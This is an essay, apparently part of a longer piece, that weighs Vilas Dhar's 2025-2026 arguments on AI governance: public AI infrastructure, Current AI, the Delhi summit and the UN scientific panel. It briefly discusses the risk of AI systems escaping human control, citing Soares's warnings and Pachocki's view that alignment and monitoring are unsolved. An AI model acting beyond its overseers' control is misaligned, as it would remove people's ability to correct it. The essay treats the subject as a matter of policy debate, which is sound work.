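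Timing is the other difficulty. In Dhar's favourite precedents, from factories to social media, the rules came late and society recovered at least partly. He uses them to argue for acting sooner, but they also make late action look survivable. If Soares is right, the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to write rules. A safeguard against that kind of failure has to exist before the system does. Dhar's 2023 demand that developers test models before release is a step towards this, but such tests may come too late if a model can already do damage inside the company that trained it.

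Another of Dhar's remedies could make the problem harder. He told WNYC that the way to loosen the technology companies' hold is to build "a massive AI capacity" across the public and civil society, including government-owned computing power. This seems harmless for wildfire and malnutrition models. For the most powerful systems, it would mean that more organisations could build something Soares thinks nobody should build, and that inspectors would have more organisations to watch. Public ownership would not make a laboratory safer if it could not steer the superintelligence it built. Dhar would need to say which capacity he wants to spread and which, if any, he would restrict.

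### His other remarks on existential risk

Two years before the radio interview, Dhar wrote at the end of the Bellagio essay that society should "re-envision governance in the 21st century" to handle the challenges of AI and keep the opportunities, instead of trying to predict every way AI might create existential risks.

For most dangers this is sensible. No committee can list in advance everything software might do wrong, and a city can run a fire brigade without predicting each fire. But a fire brigade is useful because most of the city is still standing when it arrives. When a single mistake might be impossible to recover from, somebody has to do at least some predicting, though it needn't cover every case. Soares claims that a superintelligence could go in many wrong directions and that developers can't rule them out, but he doesn't claim to know which one it would take.

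Dhar comes closest to Soares's premise in a 2025 Politico interview, *5 Questions for Vilas Dhar*. When asked which technology was overhyped, he named "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. He thought the term overstated what the technology could do. He also said that developers give these systems autonomy without really knowing how to control what they will be able to do "and what they'll become".

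He added that nobody should confuse agentic systems with human agency, because such a system might complete a task but would not do so with compassion or in a way that protects his idea of a just world. Soares starts from much the same observation, that a machine can be good at tasks without caring about people, and asks what happens when the machine is far more capable than humans.

A technology can be both overhyped and out of control. A weak system that nobody controls is mostly a nuisance, but that is reassuring only while the system stays weak, and Dhar was talking about what these systems might become.

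In the same Politico interview, he said his biggest surprise of the year was how quickly people had moved on from existential risk, "or security and governance and regulation", to asking how AI could help them now. He called this "a massively good thing" because people close to a problem were starting to feel that they could solve it. His enthusiasm is understandable, since he funds such projects, but governance was among the subjects he was glad to see people leave behind, and by September he was telling radio listeners that whether humanity thrives depends on it. He may have meant only that people should stop waiting for large bills to pass, since he also complained that debates about "massive bills" had crowded out smaller steps such as digital identity cards. Even so, by his own account, social media went wrong because people focused on practical uses and left regulation for later.

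In a June 2026 article, also in TIME, Dhar comes closer to the question of slowing down. He criticises the fear, common in Washington and Silicon Valley, that any pause to assess AI's effects on people would hand the future to China. A free society, he writes, cannot treat speed as "a substitute for consent". He defends a pause as legitimate, without calling for one, on the grounds that people have not agreed to what is happening. Doubt about whether anyone can control the technology is a separate reason for pausing, and it would remain even if everybody had agreed.

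Within months, people who build the most advanced systems were giving that second reason themselves. Deseret News (2026) reported that 1,376 engineers and other experts at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, in a passage quoted by the blogger Robin Sloan in *Pacing consensus* (2026). "Alignment" here means getting AI to pursue what people intend, so Pachocki was conceding much of what Soares had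 said about aiming. A year earlier, Dhar had said such fears appealed to people because they lacked any voice in the technology, but that explanation is hard to apply to Pachocki. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports, however, that AI executives and researchers doubted they could safely slow the race on their own and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. That supports Dhar's view that companies should not be left to govern themselves, though governments and rival laboratories are not the patients and tenants he wants included.

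## AI as civic infrastructure and the question of who governs, 2026

In 2026 Dhar argued that if companies can't restrain themselves, somebody else has to hold them to a standard. He made the case mainly by comparing AI to water, power and roads, most fully in an interview with Imminent, a publication of the translation company Translated. He said people usually call AI a product or an innovation, which leaves its harms to litigation and its inefficiencies to the market.

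Calling AI civic infrastructure implies duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Dhar said nobody asks whether a water system should answer to the public or whether electrical systems should meet safety standards. A hospital, for example, might use software to decide which patients see a specialist first. If the software is just a product, a patient it wrongly sends to the back of the queue can sue, but only if she finds out. If it is infrastructure, somebody must show that it is safe before the hospital uses it, poorer hospitals should have access to it too, and patients need a public body to hear their complaints.

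Dhar concedes that this is an uncomfortable way to think. Governments would have to acquire the technical skill to run such infrastructure well, companies would have to accept standards like zoning laws or environmental regulation, which "may come at a cost", and the public would have to take part. He doesn't estimate the cost to companies, but large ones could probably absorb it more easily than small ones, which could work against his goal of loosening the large companies' hold.

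He is also rather generous about how infrastructure gets built. He says of designing roads with the communities they connect that "that's just how we build them", but in the 1950s and 1960s American planners ran motorways through many black neighbourhoods over residents' objections. Calling something infrastructure may persuade people that they deserve a say in it, but they still have to secure that say themselves.

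AI also differs from water in ways that matter to regulators. A city's waterworks stays in one place and changes slowly, so inspectors can test for lead against the same limit every year. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, sell them around the world and replace them within months. An inspector who spends half a year on one model may finish after its maker has replaced it. Most governments also have little power over companies based abroad. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to Dickinson's *AI explained* (UN News, July 2026).

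People also agree more about what they want from water than from AI. Dhar points out that the Global North tends to treat privacy as an individual right, while many communities in the Global South regard data as a communal good. A rule letting each patient decide whether to share her health records would fit the first view but could conflict with the second.

These objections apply mostly to treating the models themselves as infrastructure. A school district's grading software is used in one place, serves families who can't easily go elsewhere, and may stay for years. An inspector could test it, then retest it whenever the supplier changed the underlying model. Private ownership needn't prevent this, since private firms already supply water and power under public rules. Dhar's comparison is a good guide for systems like these, but it is much less useful for deciding which models a laboratory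 may train.

### Questions for engineers and an example from the courts

Dhar wants the duties to start with the people who build AI. He told Imminent that he doesn't believe ethical AI exists, because ethics is "an exclusively human domain". On this view, a company can't meet its responsibility by certifying that its model is ethical, because the responsibility isn't the model's. Later in the same answer, he contradicts this by talking about holding people to account for "unethical systems", but he presumably means systems that people built irresponsibly.

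His complaint is that developers build a system first, then put it through an audit and call it responsible. He would have engineers ask these questions before they write any code or start a training run:

- Whom will the model affect?
- What will it do to the people around it, as well as to other technology?
- Have its builders taken account of what its users, beneficiaries and targets think?
- Can they deal with unexpected bias, or with results that are technically correct but socially wrong?
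- Will anyone be able to question its decisions?

An engineer designing software to rank a court's pending cases could answer all of these questions. A team about to train a general-purpose model could hardly answer the first, because customers will use the model in ways nobody has thought of yet. Either could also answer honestly and then build the system anyway. Dhar seems aware of this second problem, since he also wants legal mandates for companies and new ways to enforce standards.

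Dhar's example of AI in public institutions comes from Argentina, where an organisation he calls Data Género | IMOR AI gives judges AI tools for cases of sexual abuse and domestic violence. The organisation works closely with his foundation. The tools help judges manage their caseloads and show how judges are deciding cases overall, so that people can look for bias. Dhar says delays of years are "no longer inevitable", but he doesn't report how much time the tools have saved or whether anyone has corrected a bias they exposed.

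He then describes how governments that use AI without accountability can watch citizens more closely, sentence defendants automatically without a human judge to explain why, or score people to decide who gets food assistance or housing. He presents these as the harmful side of the technology, but the Argentine tools may carry some of the same risk. Records detailed enough to show that judges disbelieve certain women could also reveal a great deal about those women. The risk depends largely on who may search the records and for what purpose. Access to the results also matters, because an analysis of judicial bias that only judges can read would do little for public accountability.

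### Work and public AI

In February 2026, shortly before India hosted an international AI summit, Dhar applied the same thinking to jobs. In the Mint interview, which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation republished, he asked whether people want AI to double output with the same number of workers or produce the same output with half as many. He called that choice "human, not technological".

Suppose 100 officials process 10,000 benefit claims a month, and AI doubles what each of them can do. The office can now process 20,000 claims with all 100 officials, or 10,000 with 50. Each official is equally productive in both cases, so Dhar is right that the technology doesn't determine which option the office chooses, but the number of claims might. The office can use all 100 officials if it has a long backlog, but if only 10,000 people apply each month and there is no backlog, it has work for only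 50, which gives whoever pays the wages a reason to cut staff.

Dhar's favourite fields, such as health care and the courts, have much unmet need, so doubling output there is realistic if somebody will pay for it. It is less realistic for a company whose customers don't want twice as much. Dhar wants policymakers, technologists and civil society to plan for the long term, but he doesn't mention giving workers any bargaining power over the decision.

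Dhar hoped India would show another way to develop AI by creating a "public AI stack" of shared computing power, data and models that others could build on, with public investment and ownership. He acknowledged that India had limited access to advanced chips, but thought its hardest problem was talent, because private companies had hired so many of the experts. In 2025 he had told Context that India was building open-source models for private firms to use, drawing on its experience with national identity and payment systems.

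Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Summit 2026*, reports that three developers launched Indian models at the summit under the government's ₹10,000 crore (over $1 billion) IndiaAI Mission. The models support 22 Indian languages. One of the developers, Sarvam AI, is a private company. It used infrastructure from Yotta and hardware support from the American chipmaker Nvidia, according to India Science and Technology's *Sarvam AI Unveils Indigenous Multilingual Foundation Models at India AI Impact Summit*. In Sarvam's case, India has public investment without the public ownership that Dhar wanted to accompany it.

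His other example for Context was Chile. By his account, the Chilean government and its regional partners had deployed the first open-source large language model in Spanish, which anyone could use for free. He called it "a digital public good". Free use is valuable to a small firm or a clinic that can't afford a commercial model, but it leaves open who chose the model's training text and who will decide what goes into the next version.

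Some experts doubt that governments should pay for models at all. In *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical*, Kapur and Narayanan (2026) warn against using India's identity and payment systems as a complete blueprint for AI. They argue that the best models are extremely expensive, while open ones often trail them by only months and are good enough for most public purposes, so a government would do better to adapt an open model to local conditions. Like Dhar, they still want the state to pay for public-interest work that private firms won't do. Their approach is cheaper, but it leaves governments dependent on outside developers to keep releasing good models.

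The last of Dhar's hopes for India fits badly with the rest of his argument. He told Mint that AI there has to be "an invisible infrastructure", and that it doesn't matter to a person whether AI is running a service as long as the service works. But it would matter to someone the service refused, because she can't question an algorithm she doesn't know exists. Four months later, Dhar was demanding that people in her position have a right to know.

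### Graduates, a pope and a president

That demand appears in his June 2026 TIME article, which opens with graduates at the University of Arizona booing Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he told them they would shape AI's future. Dhar considers their anger justified because technology executives had asked people to believe they would benefit from a change they had never consented to. He may be right about the cause, but the booing doesn't show what the graduates wanted. Some may have wanted a say in AI, and others less of it.

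Dhar then compares two documents from that spring. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical of 25 May, Pope Leo XIV warned against entrusting lethal and irreversible decisions to machines, and against concentrating data, algorithms and platforms in a few hands. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that, as Dhar reads it, is mainly about how America can stay ahead of China.

According to Dhar, the order has officials test the most advanced models in secret, using benchmarks they develop with the models' developers. Officials and companies together choose "trusted partners" who get access before the public, and the government may see a model up to 30 days before those partners do. Companies take part voluntarily. The order provides no public hearing or comment period and creates no enforceable rights.

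Dhar's complaint about rights is weaker than it looks, because American executive orders routinely end by denying that they create any right, "substantive or procedural". The lack of a hearing or comment period is better evidence, because the White House could have provided either. Dhar also cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks spoke to Trump before he postponed an earlier draft. He objects that they had access to Trump and the public didn't, though he doesn't claim to know what they said.

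Dhar doesn't discuss the case for some of the secrecy. If officials published a detailed test of whether a model could help someone attack a power station, they might teach people how to attack one. But they could still publish what kinds of danger they test for, which models passed, and whether any testers disagreed.

The article ends with what Dhar calls "ordinary democracy". He wants a public hearing before a school district buys a grading algorithm, and a right for people to know when a model has been used to judge them and to appeal. He also wants the public to review decisions about the most advanced models. Procurement rules, in his view, should require an agency to establish who would gain from a system, who might be harmed and who could contest the results before buying it.

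These proposals go further than the registry and literacy lessons he proposed in 2025. The right of appeal is the biggest step, because it would give a rejected job applicant some power without requiring her to join a committee or persuade a company to listen. An appeal would need a reviewer who could overturn the decision, and it would still come after the harm. The hearing gives people less power, because a school board could listen to every parent in the district and still buy the software.

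The article also corrects a weakness in the infrastructure argument. In the Imminent interview, Dhar mostly looks to government to make AI accountable, although he warns that governments can abuse it. In June he describes a government that has joined the companies in shutting the public out. Even a city-owned waterworks would not be publicly accountable if officials met suppliers in private and published nothing.

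### Who would enforce the rules?

Two members of the public had already pressed Dhar on enforcement in September 2025. David, the bioethics professor who called WNYC, said he couldn't argue with anything Dhar had said "except the enforceability". He said nobody clears AI tools before release, or even labels them so people know which need closer scrutiny. He wanted an equivalent of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical devices for fire safety. A listener then wrote in to ask how anyone would enforce the UN's guidelines when companies break rules until they are caught and then pay small penalties.

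Dhar's first answer was public AI capacity, which would need trained people and data as well as computers. He gave the example of a community that faces rising seas and needs a model to help it choose between supporting its mangroves and building new dock walls. No private company sells such a model, so somebody has to finance it as a public good. He also said regulation should do more than limit companies. A government can fund research and publicly owned applications, as well as limit surveillance and let people opt out. He accepted that regulation moves more slowly than technology.

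This answer is reasonable, but it addresses a different question. A public alternative puts pressure on a company when the people the company treats badly are customers who can leave. The coastal community would be a customer, but a patient whose insurer uses software to reject her claim is not. The insurer chose the software and may be happy with it. The patient needs a regulator or a court, but Dhar did not mention inspectors, licences or fines.

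David's proposal fits the comparison with electricity better than Dhar's own reply, because safety testers can examine private products without building rival ones. Dhar moved toward this idea in the Imminent interview, when he compared AI standards to zoning laws. A zoning board can block a building, but he hasn't said who would have that power over an AI system.

### What Current AI has raised and built

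The public alternative at least has an organisation behind it, Current AI. Dhar told WNYC that he hoped this "new initiative" would gather about $2.5 billion. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, reported that it launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with support from the French government, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropies. The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives the initial investment as $400 million and the partners' goal as $2.5 billion over five years.

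Commitments to Current AI had passed $400 million by July 2026, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). This was about 16 per cent of its target, with more than a quarter of the five years gone, and apparently little more than it had started with. Current AI had only just begun to spend the money. Even the full target, about $500 million a year, would be towards the lower end of the cost estimates that Dhar's UN advisory body had cited.

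Current AI has so far built small but working products, including Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot made in seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed and released openly, along with its data and training methods. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* says that users can see how much time and energy they have spent and delete all their data with one click. The chatbot doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to keep talking. It is the first stage of a 12-month effort to build an easy-to-use product entirely from open-source parts.

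The other product is a handheld device that Current AI developed with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme. It answers speech without needing a connection to a data centre, according to The Tribune's *Digital India Bhashini Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch Vyoma*. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* describes a live demonstration in which the device worked offline and supported more than 22 languages. It could help a farmer who speaks no English and has a poor phone signal, though getting from a successful demonstration to a device that farmers use would take much more work.

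Neither product yet provides the massive capacity Dhar described on the radio. In Current AI's launch release (2025), President Macron promised access to computing power for many partners, which would come closer to that capacity. Current AI has instead mostly combined and adapted others' work, much as Kapur and Narayanan recommend. Dhar may not mind, since he told Imminent that it was "unrealistic" to expect public institutions to innovate at the private sector's speed and scale. A public system that follows some months behind may be the most he can expect.

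Current AI takes money from companies whose hold on AI Dhar wants to loosen, including Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says its backers are "funders" rather than investors, so they don't expect a financial return. They could still decline to give again, and Current AI has about $2 billion left to raise.

### The Delhi summit and the UN panel

Dhar also hoped for better international institutions. In an article listed by the World Economic Forum, he wrote that India's February 2026 summit could be very different from the usual technology conference, though people might mistake it for one. He was due to speak on three panels there.

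The summit was more open than its predecessors. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that about 600,000 people took part, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris the year before. The Indian government let the general public in, set up expert groups beforehand and put civil society sessions on the main programme. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge all this in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, and they held their own event there for more than 400 experts.

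But the organisers did not allow civil society to attend on the day the Prime Minister spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Hickok and colleagues say that the wider discussions had little connection to the decisions governments made. More than 90 countries signed the summit's declaration, which has no mechanism for checking whether they keep their voluntary commitments. Alanoca and Okolo add that the only all-women panel, where the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson criticised the exclusion of civil society, was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

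These critics have a stake in the matter because they belong to the groups that want more influence, but they also credit the organisers with what they did well, and the closed day is a fact. On Arnstein's ladder, civil society reached consultation in Delhi, and the Indian government decided when to admit it.

Dhar told WNYC that he wanted the UN's scientific panel to have credible experts who "aren't merely employees of large tech companies". His foundation also has an interest in the UN's AI work. Cheney reports that it funds the UN's digital technologies office to design centres for narrowing the AI divide.

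The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They include Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, according to UN News' *The world is looking to you for clarity*, which covered their first meeting in March 2026. This broadly matches what Dhar asked for. But serving in a personal capacity offers limited assurance of independence, because executives from Google and OpenAI sat on Dhar's own advisory body on the same terms.

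The panel's preliminary report, published in July, supports much of his case. According to Dickinson's summary, many developing countries depend on AI that they can't build, inspect, audit or adapt. More than 40 governance frameworks exist, but hardly anyone tests whether they work, and AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. The report also lists loss of control as a risk, a subject Dhar had partly set aside as science fiction when he answered Soares.

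The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need reliable evidence before they make rules, but the technology may have changed by the time they get it. Water regulators rarely have this problem. One response is to make developers prove that a system is safe before releasing it, which is roughly what David had asked for on the radio. The panel can't require that because its role is only to assess evidence.

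Its work was meant to inform the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. CADE reported that civil society groups complained of unequal participation there as well. The next AI summit will also be in Geneva, in 2027, and Alanoca and Okolo want support for participants who would struggle with visas and the cost of one of the world's most expensive cities.
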